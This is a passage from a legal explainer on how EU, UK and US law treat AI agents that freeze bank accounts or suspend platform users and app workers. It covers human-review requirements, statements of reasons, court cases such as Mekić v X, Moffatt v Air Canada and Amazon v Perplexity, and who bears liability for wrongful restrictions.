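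The rules have exceptions for serious crime and for cases in which giving notice or an explanation would be unlawful. A bank that closes an account over suspected laundering may therefore give the customer much less notice and no reason. If the bakery's bank wanted to close the account because the business was unprofitable, the owner would have 90 days to find another bank, or two months under an older contract. The 90-day rule wouldn't apply to a freeze over the three transfers.

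### Human intervention under EU money-laundering law

The EU's Regulation 2024/1624 on money laundering will apply from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5), which the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) sets out, lets banks make decisions with automated processes or AI systems on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks under the regulation.
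- Some decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention" to make sure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The second condition covers decisions to start, refuse or continue a relationship with a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without such a relationship, and to make customer checks stricter or lighter. Freezing an existing account isn't on the list. A customer could argue that a freeze of several months amounts to refusing to continue the relationship. The argument would be much weaker for the bakery, whose account was working again on Tuesday.

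The third condition has no such list, so the bakery's owner may have a right to an explanation and to challenge the freeze, even if the freeze needs no human intervention. But the exception for reports could remove much of this right. If the bank reported the transfers and froze the account for the same reason, it can hardly explain the freeze without hinting at the report. A fair reading would keep the report's existence secret but still let the bank ask about the transfers.

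The regulation doesn't define meaningful human intervention or state plainly that it must come before the decision takes effect. Closing an account is rarely urgent, so there's no good reason to leave the intervention until afterwards.

EU banks will also have to hold back suspicious transactions, report them, and follow any instructions from the authorities. If the authorities don't object within three working days of the report, the bank can go ahead after assessing the risk. This is less than half the UK's initial waiting period, but the wait would still run past the bakery's payday if the bank made the report on Friday evening.

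### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

A second EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December 2026, and a final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The Council had already approved the text, on 29 October according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) or on 5 November according to The Portugal Brief. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 is the earliest likely date.

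The regulation will give banks more reason to stop payments. The sending bank will have to check for fraud before it sends money, and the receiving bank before it makes the money available. A bank that skips the check can be liable for the loss. Banks will also have to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, unless the bank has good grounds to suspect the consumer of fraud or gross negligence.

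The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) reports an October ruling about a Polish customer who lost about €700 after entering her login details on a fake website. The Court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, though it can try to recover the money from the customer later. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. An EU bank that used a filter like Bank of America's to reject refunds would have to show that the filter's indicators amounted to such grounds.

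All of this makes missed fraud, but not wrongful freezes, more expensive for banks, so a bank that counts only its own costs will restrict more accounts.

The agreed text (Council of the EU, 2026) contains some safeguards against this. A receiving bank can return money it holds under money-laundering law if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. It must return the money only when it has strong, consistent and undisputed evidence and there is no plausible alternative explanation. Under this standard a court can examine the evidence, whereas the test in *Shah* is whether an employee's suspicion was sincere. An agent's findings fit the EU standard more easily, but they must be strong enough to meet it.

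In the bakery's case, the bank could have held the $9,600 before it reached the account and left the other $4,400 alone. Wedding deposits are a plausible explanation for the transfers, so the bank wouldn't have had to return them. If the agent returned them anyway, the bakery might have to cancel its ingredient orders, and lifting a freeze on Tuesday wouldn't fix that.

A bank also can't end a customer's contract, or turn someone away later, solely because another bank reported them, unless it has assessed the information. The text doesn't require a person to make that assessment. But if the decision also falls under the money-laundering regulation, Article 76(5) will require human intervention before the bank can rely on an agent to end the relationship.

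## What rules apply when a platform suspends a user or a worker?

A social platform in the EU normally has to explain a suspension by the day it takes effect, whereas a bank often has to hide its reasons for freezing an account. In the United States, a platform rarely has to justify a suspension. In some places, people who find work through an app have stronger rights than ordinary users, because losing the account means losing their income.

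### What can a suspended user in the EU demand?

The main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Suppose the bakery's owner has a page on a large social platform and posts a photo of a birthday cake shaped like a designer handbag. The platform's AI agent mistakes the photo for an advert for counterfeit goods and suspends the page.

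The owner can start with the platform's published terms, which Article 14 requires to explain in plain language what restrictions the platform can impose and how it uses algorithms and human review. The platform must also enforce its rules objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Even if the cake photo broke a rule, the owner could argue that losing the whole page over one photo is disproportionate.

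Article 17 entitles the owner to a statement of reasons. It has to identify the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform applied and why the photo broke it. It must also disclose whether software detected the photo or made the decision, and explain how to appeal. A message that the page "violated our community standards" wouldn't be enough, but something like this might be:

> We suspended your page today because our automated system identified your photo of 3 May as an advert for counterfeit goods, which section 4 of our terms prohibits. No person reviewed this decision. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, take the dispute to an independent body or go to court.

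The owner would then know which photo caused the problem and could send another one with a slice missing.

Article 17 has few exceptions, mainly for spam and orders from authorities. But it applies only when the platform objects to something the user provided, such as a post or profile picture. If the agent locks the page because of a suspicious login, the owner may have no right to a statement of reasons under the DSA.

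Article 20 gives the owner at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform has to handle the complaint in a timely way, but the article sets no fixed deadline. Small companies are exempt from this duty but still have to give reasons under Article 17. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Under an appeal system like that, the owner couldn't submit the second photo.

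If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the owner choose a certified dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which normally has 90 days to reach a non-binding decision. The owner can also go to court at any stage.

Under Article 23, platforms must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only after warning them and only for a reasonable time. They must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. An agent that only counts strikes wouldn't meet this standard, because it would treat five illegal posts out of ten the same as five out of 5,000. The article wouldn't help the owner, because one photo isn't frequent misuse and a platform doesn't have to give this warning before suspending someone for breaking its own rules.

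Under the DSA, an agent can find the photo, suspend the page and write the statement of reasons without any person taking part. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions also apply if the effect on the owner is serious enough. Once the owner complains, qualified staff have to supervise the platform's decision on the complaint, which can't be made solely by automated means.

It is less clear how much those staff have to do. The ban on solely automated decisions applies to each complaint, so the better reading is that someone has to consider every one. Under that reading, it would not be enough for a supervisor to check 20 of the 1,000 complaints an agent decides each day, though a platform might argue that this is supervision. The agent could still gather the evidence and draft the reply.

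### Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate, posted criticism on X of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software detected the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his account. He could still log in and post, but for five days his posts didn't appear in searches or in the timelines of people who didn't follow him. Hidden restrictions like this are called shadow bans.

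Mekić learned of the restriction from other users. When he wrote to X, it replied automatically that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". A review then found that the post hadn't broken X's rules, and X lifted the restriction without telling him. In January 2024, three months after the restriction began, X's lawyers confirmed which post had caused it.

He sued X twice, both times without a lawyer. In the first case, under the EU's procedure for small cross-border claims, he asked the court to declare that X had broken its contract and acted unlawfully. He also asked for a proper statement of reasons, an effective way to contact X, and a $1.87 refund on his paid subscription.

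The Amsterdam District Court (2024) held on 5 July that X had broken the contract and ordered the refund. X's terms allowed it to stop paid services "at any time and for any reason", but the judge found this clause unfair to consumers, so X couldn't rely on it. The judge also ordered X to give Mekić a working contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. The DSA requires platforms to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, and an email address that produced a standard reply didn't qualify.

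The judge agreed that X had breached Article 17 and rejected its argument that it was too big to explain every restriction. But the judge didn't declare that X had acted unlawfully or order it to provide a new statement of reasons. By then Mekić knew why X had restricted him, and he hadn't claimed any harm from the missing explanation. A platform that explains a restriction only after the user sues may therefore face no penalty in that lawsuit for the delay. X pointed out at the hearing that the small claims procedure offered no appeal.

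Other users may recover more. A Belgian court awarded €27,279 to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, over hidden restrictions Meta imposed (Leerssen, 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). The case relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

In Mekić's second case, also about the GDPR, X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision because people had chosen the detection system's settings. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) disagreed in a ruling on 4 July 2024, because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this particular account. On that reasoning, a company couldn't call an agent's decision human just because its managers had written the agent's policy.

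The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly, because he used the account professionally and a suspicion of child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. It accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated a post, but faulted X for not keeping him informed. The case concerned his right to information, so the court didn't have to decide whether the automated restriction was lawful.

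X had a month to hand over his data, including his entries in Guano, its internal log of actions on accounts. It released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and Leiden University (2025) reported that X had gone back to court to try to stop the penalty. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal judges read the full notes and considered X's objections one by one. They let X withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots. X had to disclose most of the rest because it had described only general risks.

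X faces a penalty of €4,000 for each day it doesn't comply, as MLex reported in *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026). The ruling suggests that other EU account holders can use a GDPR request to obtain much of a platform's audit log. But Mekić, whose account was restricted for five days, waited two and a half years for the ruling.

### Why do US users usually lose?

A US user in Mekić's position would probably lose. The main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material someone else provided. US courts regard removing a post as a publishing decision, and closing an account as removing everything its owner has posted. So a claim over a closed account usually fails, even if the platform made an obvious mistake.

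Another part of Section 230 protects platforms that remove material they consider objectionable, if they act in good faith. Platforms often prefer the publisher rule, which doesn't require good faith. A judge can then dismiss the case before the platform has to disclose how it made the decision, so the user may never see the log.

A suspended user can rarely rely on the contract either. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian journalist, sued Twitter (now X) after it banned her permanently in 2018. She argued, among other things, that the company had changed its rules without the notice it had promised. The California Court of Appeal held in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021) that Section 230 barred her claims. Twitter's terms also let it suspend an account "for any or no reason", much like the clause the Amsterdam judge refused to enforce. Constitutional claims fail too, because the First Amendment restricts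 the government, not private companies.

#### Claims that survive

A user who sues over a suspension has a better chance if the platform made them a specific promise. Twitter banned the journalist Alex Berenson in 2021 over posts about COVID-19 vaccines. He sued, and a federal judge dismissed most of his claims but allowed those based on contract and broken promises, because Berenson said a Twitter vice-president had given him direct assurances about his posts. Twitter settled in 2022 and restored his account.

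In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken a promise to act against scam adverts. The court asked whether the duty came from Meta's role as a publisher or from its promise. A suspended user who can identify a clear promise, such as a warning before any ban, could try the same argument. But most platforms promise little in their terms and reserve wide powers for themselves.

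A claim for money may also be easier to separate from a platform's decisions about what to publish. If a platform closes a video channel and keeps advertising income that the owner has already earned, a court can order payment without deciding whether the closure was right.

#### Does it matter that an AI agent made the decision?

No US ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to treat an account closure differently because an AI agent made the decision. Section 230 doesn't require a person to be involved in the decision, and courts have long applied it to automated moderation. The lawsuit over Meta's Muse agent could raise the question, but it is still at an early stage.

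A user might have a better chance suing over the agent's written explanation than over the suspension itself. No other user wrote the explanation, so it is arguably the platform's own statement. If the platform falsely told the bakery's customers that the page had sold counterfeit goods, Section 230 might not protect that statement, though it would probably still protect the suspension.

Constitutional law is less settled here. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that protection would still apply if the owners let a language model decide what was hateful and remove it, since perhaps no person would have made an expressive choice. The answer could affect laws such as a 2021 Texas act that requires large platforms to explain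 removals and hear appeals. The Court sent the dispute over that act back to the lower courts.

### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gives them stronger protection than the DSA gives social media users. Its rules on automated decisions cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

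Under Article 10(5), any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account, or does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The article has no exception for fraud, safety or short holds, so a delivery company's agent couldn't place even a 24-hour hold on a courier's account. The agent could still flag the account and collect evidence for a person to assess.

| | Social media user (DSA) | App worker (Platform Work Directive) |
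|---|---|---|
| Who can impose the restriction? | An agent alone, subject to the GDPR | Only a person |
| When are written reasons due? | When the restriction takes effect | When the restriction takes effect |
| How soon must the company answer a complaint? | In a timely way, with no fixed limit | Within two weeks |
| What happens if the restriction was wrong? | The company has to reverse it | The company has to correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation |

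The ban on automatic holds means the company needs someone on duty who can act if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning or a thief takes over a courier's account. A large company can afford that more easily than a small one. The ban does little harm in ordinary fare disputes, because a hold on weak evidence would rarely be worthwhile anyway.

Article 11 requires written reasons even if the software only supported a decision that a person made, so a company can't avoid this requirement by having an employee approve the agent's recommendations. Workers must also be able to discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority for that role.

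A worker can ask for a review of a decision and must get a detailed written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company has to correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". Taken literally, this means the correction could be due before the reply. If a courier asks for a review ten days after a suspension, the reply might not come until day 24, ten days after the company should have corrected the mistake. National laws could fix this by counting both periods from the request.

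Article 11 also excludes "business users", an earlier EU regulation's term for people who sell goods or services to consumers through a platform. Some self-employed drivers may fall into this group. Drivers who do would keep the right to a human decision under Article 10, but would have to rely on the earlier regulation for the right to receive reasons and to complain. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing that regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus.

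The directive also requires companies to give staff who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them, and companies can't dismiss or discipline these staff for doing that job. Companies can't use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or data about their emotional state, which limits the evidence an agent can consult. For serious breaches of these rules, data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

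#### Which countries met the deadline?

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany missed the deadline. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had urged the government to present a bill before December.

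The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A court in a country without the new law has to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it can't create a right that the law doesn't contain. Until the law changes, a worker there has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which allows some automated suspensions.

### What counts as a human decision?

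The directive requires a human to decide but doesn't define how much that person has to consider. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's two rulings of 4 April 2023 on ride-hailing drivers are a useful guide, although the court was applying the GDPR rather than the directive.

In the first case, Uber had deactivated drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and asked for information about how it had reached the decisions. Uber replied that the decisions weren't solely automated because employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021.

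The appeal court found that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and the reviewers had made their decisions at an office in Kraków without hearing from the drivers. Uber therefore had to explain the logic behind the deactivations. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

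In practice, the company had to prove that its review was real. A log entry such as "approved by reviewer 58" wouldn't prove that, because it doesn't show what the reviewer read or whether the driver had a chance to respond.

The second case involved Ola, an Indian company that then operated in Britain. Its software assigned each driver a fraud probability score and kept a profile of their earnings. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used these scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and fares. In 2021 a lower court had found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers for invalid trips without human involvement.

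If other courts apply the same test to the directive, an employee who approves an agent's recommendation in seconds won't count as the person who made the decision. Umair Ayyub's case in Australia would be harder to decide, because Uber's reviewers read the courier's reply. A court could still call their role symbolic, since under their instructions his explanation couldn't change the result.

### Foodinho

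Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to reach a person or contest automated decisions, including decisions that excluded them from work.

The authority opened its next investigation after a 26-year-old courier died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After his death, Foodinho sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million over its handling of data on more than 35,000 couriers. It found that the company still scored couriers and assigned orders automatically without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It also ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account.

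The second fine suggests that the first wasn't enough to make the company change its systems. It also shows why platforms can't leave the wording of a notice until last. Software can easily send a standard accusation, but a courier who gets one can't tell what to dispute.

### Seattle's deactivation ordinance

US federal law gives app workers no general right to a human decision, but some states and cities have their own rules. Seattle's ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to companies with at least 250 app-based workers.

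A company normally has to investigate fairly and give 14 days' notice before it deactivates a worker. The notice must include the reasons and the records the company relied on. A person has to review the deactivation, and the worker can challenge it. The company can act without the 14 days' notice for egregious misconduct, such as assault.

The notice period gives workers time to respond while they are still earning, which the EU directive doesn't. That could prevent most of the harm from a mistake about ratings or late deliveries. The ordinance also bars companies from deactivating workers solely because of their average customer rating. Under that rule, Uber couldn't have removed Ayyub for his rating alone.

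Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance in court, but a federal judge refused to block it while the case continued. The ordinance covers delivery and many other kinds of app work. Drivers who carry passengers for Uber or Lyft instead fall under Washington state law, which has its own appeal process.

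## Who is liable when a restriction was wrong?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own money, make a contract on its own behalf or be sued. When an agent freezes the wrong account, a court has to attribute the freeze to a person or company, usually the deployer. The account holder then needs a legal claim that covers the loss, and many of the available claims are poorly suited to a frozen account.

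Suppose that $250 of the bakery's $1,150 is late-payment charges, and the other $900 is profit the owner would have made on an order the bakery had to cancel.

### Who answers for the agent's acts?

The best-known ruling on this involves a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused. Another page on its website ruled out applications after travel.

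In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 for the difference in fares.

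The Air Canada chatbot decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline never explained why it thought the chatbot should be responsible for its own actions. The case also concerned wrong information rather than an action such as freezing an account. But that difference makes the airline's argument weaker for a bank, because the bank has to connect the agent to its systems and give it permission to act.

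California has put the principle into a statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell (2025), who wrote the bill, mentions chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, but the wording also covers a bank, its vendor and the model developer.

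AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't create a new claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on that defence "narrow but targeted". In California, the bakery's bank couldn't argue that the agent had acted alone, but it could still argue that the account agreement allowed the freeze, that it couldn't have foreseen the loss, or that the vendor was partly to blame.

Federal law takes a similar approach to contracts. According to Baker McKenzie, a US statute from 2000 lets "electronic agents" make binding contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The statute leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

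### How far does *Amazon v. Perplexity* reach?

The most prominent US appeal ruling on responsibility for AI agents concerns online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. A district judge barred the assistant in March 2026. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban.

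The result depended on how the assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes in detail:

1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

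The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant couldn't do so in the legal sense, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and that word refers to a person. The opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The judges also wrote that they weren't setting up a new legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, "including tort claims", which cover civil wrongs such as negligence or defamation. They relied partly on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, since the anti-hacking law carries criminal penalties. That rule wouldn't help a bank in a dispute over a frozen account.

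Still, the reasoning suggests that the deployer is liable. The bank uses its agent much as the shopper uses Comet, so the freeze is the bank's act. Whether the same reasoning protects the vendor depends on how the product works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result could change if a company's servers contacted the other system directly. A vendor's servers do this when the vendor runs the agent on them and sends the freeze instruction to the bank's system.

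Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, thinks the opinion invites courts to examine closely what the provider does, and that at some undefined point the provider would become the one who acts. A software trade association that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing argued that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on 10 September.

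According to a footnote in the opinion, the ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A platform can therefore still suspend a customer whose agent breaks its terms, even if nobody has broken the anti-hacking law.

### Which claims can an account holder bring?

#### Breach of contract

The account holder has to show that the bank broke a term of the contract and that this caused the loss. The main obstacle is usually the clause that lets the bank restrict an account when it suspects fraud. If the clause covers the restriction, the bank hasn't broken the contract, even though the account holder was innocent.

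The owner could argue that the bank used the clause unreasonably or in bad faith. This argument is stronger for the unrelated $4,400, and the audit log would support it. US courts imply a duty of good faith into contracts but seldom let it override a clear term. EU law on unfair terms protects consumers, so a sole trader can't rely on it for a business account. English law gives businesses some protection against unreasonable standard terms.

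Even after proving a breach, the owner may not recover the whole loss. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, which the makers needed as a pattern for a new one. The mill stood idle, but its owners couldn't recover their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect that a delay would keep the mill shut. The bakery's bank can see regular wages and bills leaving the account, so it could foresee late-payment charges, but it might not have foreseen the cancelled order.

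US law can limit what customers recover more tightly for electronic payments from business accounts. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small variations, a bank that fails to make a transfer it had agreed to make generally owes expenses and lost interest. It owes further losses, such as lost profits, only if it agreed to that in writing. Without such an agreement, the customer could not recover the $900.

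#### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the account holder has to prove that the bank owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused damage. Carelessness might be fairly easy to show if the bank let an agent freeze whole accounts with nobody on duty until Monday. But courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss.

An English case from 1973, *Spartan Steel*, shows which losses courts compensate. Contractors cut a power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory could recover for the metal that the power cut damaged and for the profit on that batch. It couldn't recover the profit on four more batches it would have melted during the cut, because that loss didn't follow from damage to its property. Freezing an account damages no property, so the bakery's whole loss resembles the lost profit on those four batches. US courts reach similar results and usually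 limit customers to what their contracts let them recover.

Careless statements are an exception. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because the airline owed its customer reasonable care in what it said, the chatbot's answer was wrong, and Moffatt reasonably relied on it. A freeze alone doesn't fit this exception, because it gives the owner no statement to rely on. But if the bank's chatbot had told the owner on Friday that the wages would go out despite the freeze, and the owner had therefore turned down a loan from a relative, the bakery might have a claim like Moffatt's.

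#### A false fraud marker

A record of suspected fraud can harm an account holder for years after a freeze ends. If the bank has shared that record with other banks, the account holder may have a claim for defamation. Defamation usually requires a false statement to someone else that harms the person's reputation, and in England the harm must be serious.

Banks often have a defence called qualified privilege, which protects honest statements to people with a legitimate interest in receiving them, such as other banks. To defeat it, the account holder has to prove malice, which is hard when software wrote the entry, because the employee who sent it may have believed it and the agent has no motives to examine. US law also protects banks that report suspected crimes to the authorities.

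Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank must investigate if a consumer disputes an entry through the agency that holds it. The consumer can sue if the bank fails to investigate properly, and for wilful violations a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss. But a consumer normally can't sue the bank just for sending the wrong information, and the act may not cover an entry about a business account.

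The credit-reporting act could also matter to vendors. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* mentions *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a case filed in January 2026, in which the claimants argue that the company's AI profiles of job applicants are consumer reports under the act. If that argument succeeds, a vendor that compiles fraud scores about people and sells them to banks could face a similar claim.

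#### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. In a 2023 case against the Austrian post office, the Court of Justice held that the person must prove a breach, some damage and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to be serious, so distress can qualify.

Article 82 of the GDPR probably offers the best claim for someone whose account an agent froze unlawfully in the EU. It covers losses that are purely financial, and a company that broke the rules can avoid liability only by proving that it wasn't in any way responsible for the harm. Like Article 22, it protects sole traders but not limited companies.

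The parties would probably argue most about causation. Suppose a court finds that the bank broke Article 22 by letting the agent freeze the bakery's account alone. The bank could reply that an employee would have frozen it too. The owner could answer that the only employee who looked at the case lifted the freeze within 20 minutes. But by then the contracts were in the file. If the bank's only breach was a poor explanation, the owner would have to show that a better one would have ended the freeze sooner. The earlier timeline suggests it wouldn't have, because nobody was there to read the owner's reply.

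#### Unfair practices

Both the EU and the United States prohibit unfair or misleading business practices. An example would be a bank advertising round-the-clock help with frozen accounts when nobody who can lift a freeze is available at weekends.

In the EU, consumers harmed by such a practice can seek compensation, but business customers can't use those rules. In the United States, regulators enforce the main federal prohibitions, as they did against Bank of America. State laws vary. California's main statute lets private claimants recover money the company took from them, but not lost profits. Massachusetts lets businesses sue and recover double or triple damages for a wilful violation. Some states exempt banks altogether.

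### Why the EU's new product liability rules won't help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks promising for people harmed by AI. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases. A claimant can sue the vendor without a contract with it, as well as the maker of a defective component, which might include the model developer.

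The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only people who have suffered one of these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

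Losing access to money isn't on the list. The directive's preamble states that purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. Even if the bakery's ingredients had spoiled because the freeze left it unable to pay for refrigeration, the owner couldn't claim for them, since the bakery uses them only for work.

A few account restrictions could still qualify. If a platform's agent mistakenly closes an account and permanently deletes 20 years of family photos, the user has lost personal data. A user whose doctor diagnoses depression after a long freeze has suffered a listed injury and could claim the financial losses that follow from it. Both users would still need to prove that the software was defective, and a wrong decision doesn't necessarily prove that.

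The European Commission proposed a second law that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend largely on national law and the GDPR.

### Can the account holder sue the vendor?

The most developed theory for suing a vendor comes from US discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

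The federal laws he relied on cover employers and their agents. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on behalf of another. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed because employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting applicants. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, her conclusion relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had.

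In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In June 2026 she largely rejected another attempt to dismiss the case (Fellows, 2026). The law firm Duane Morris notes that this wasn't a final ruling on the merits, so no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

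The law normally defines an agent as someone the principal controls, and it's hard to say that Workday's customers control it when they can't inspect its decision rules. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. On this view, a vendor is an agent if its software scores and rejects people, but not if it only supplies a database.

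The bakery's bank has similar powers over its own vendor, but calling the vendor an agent wouldn't help the bakery's owner much. Discrimination law makes an employer's agents directly liable because Congress included them in the definition of an employer. Contract law has no such provision, and an agent usually isn't liable under a contract between its principal and a customer. Mobley's theory is more useful to an employee who loses a work account because of a discriminatory score.

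### How do the companies divide the loss?

If the bank has to compensate the owner, it may try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor may then make a claim against the model developer. Their contracts will mostly decide how much each can recover. Software contracts often contain a liability cap, which limits how much one company can claim from the other.

Suppose a bank pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A faulty update then freezes the accounts of 2,000 innocent customers, who lose $300 each. If they all recover their losses, the bank owes $600,000 but can collect at most $200,000 from the vendor, even if the vendor caused the whole problem. The bank therefore has good reason to test updates itself.

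An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Model developers often promise this for copyright claims over what their models produce, but those promises don't cover a mistaken account freeze. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell expects the Workday case to raise the risk of disputes between vendors and employers over indemnities.

Colorado's 2026 act limits such indemnities for the automated decisions it covers, but it excludes fraud prevention, so the limit probably wouldn't affect the contract behind the bakery freeze. Under the GDPR, a contract can divide the cost between the companies but can't reduce what the account holder receives. Each company responsible for the same harm may have to pay the full compensation, and can then recover a share from the others.

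A sensible contract would place each risk on the company that can control it most cheaply. The vendor should pay if its software enters the wrong account number or bypasses an approval step. The bank should pay if it set the threshold too low or had too few reviewers. The model developer should be responsible if it changes a model without the promised notice. In the bakery's case, the bank's choices mattered most, because the bank could have limited the agent to short holds.

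#### Insurance

An indemnity is worth little if the vendor can't pay, so the bank will want the vendor to have insurance. A standard US general liability policy covers injury, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation, but not most purely financial losses. The vendor needs professional liability insurance for those.

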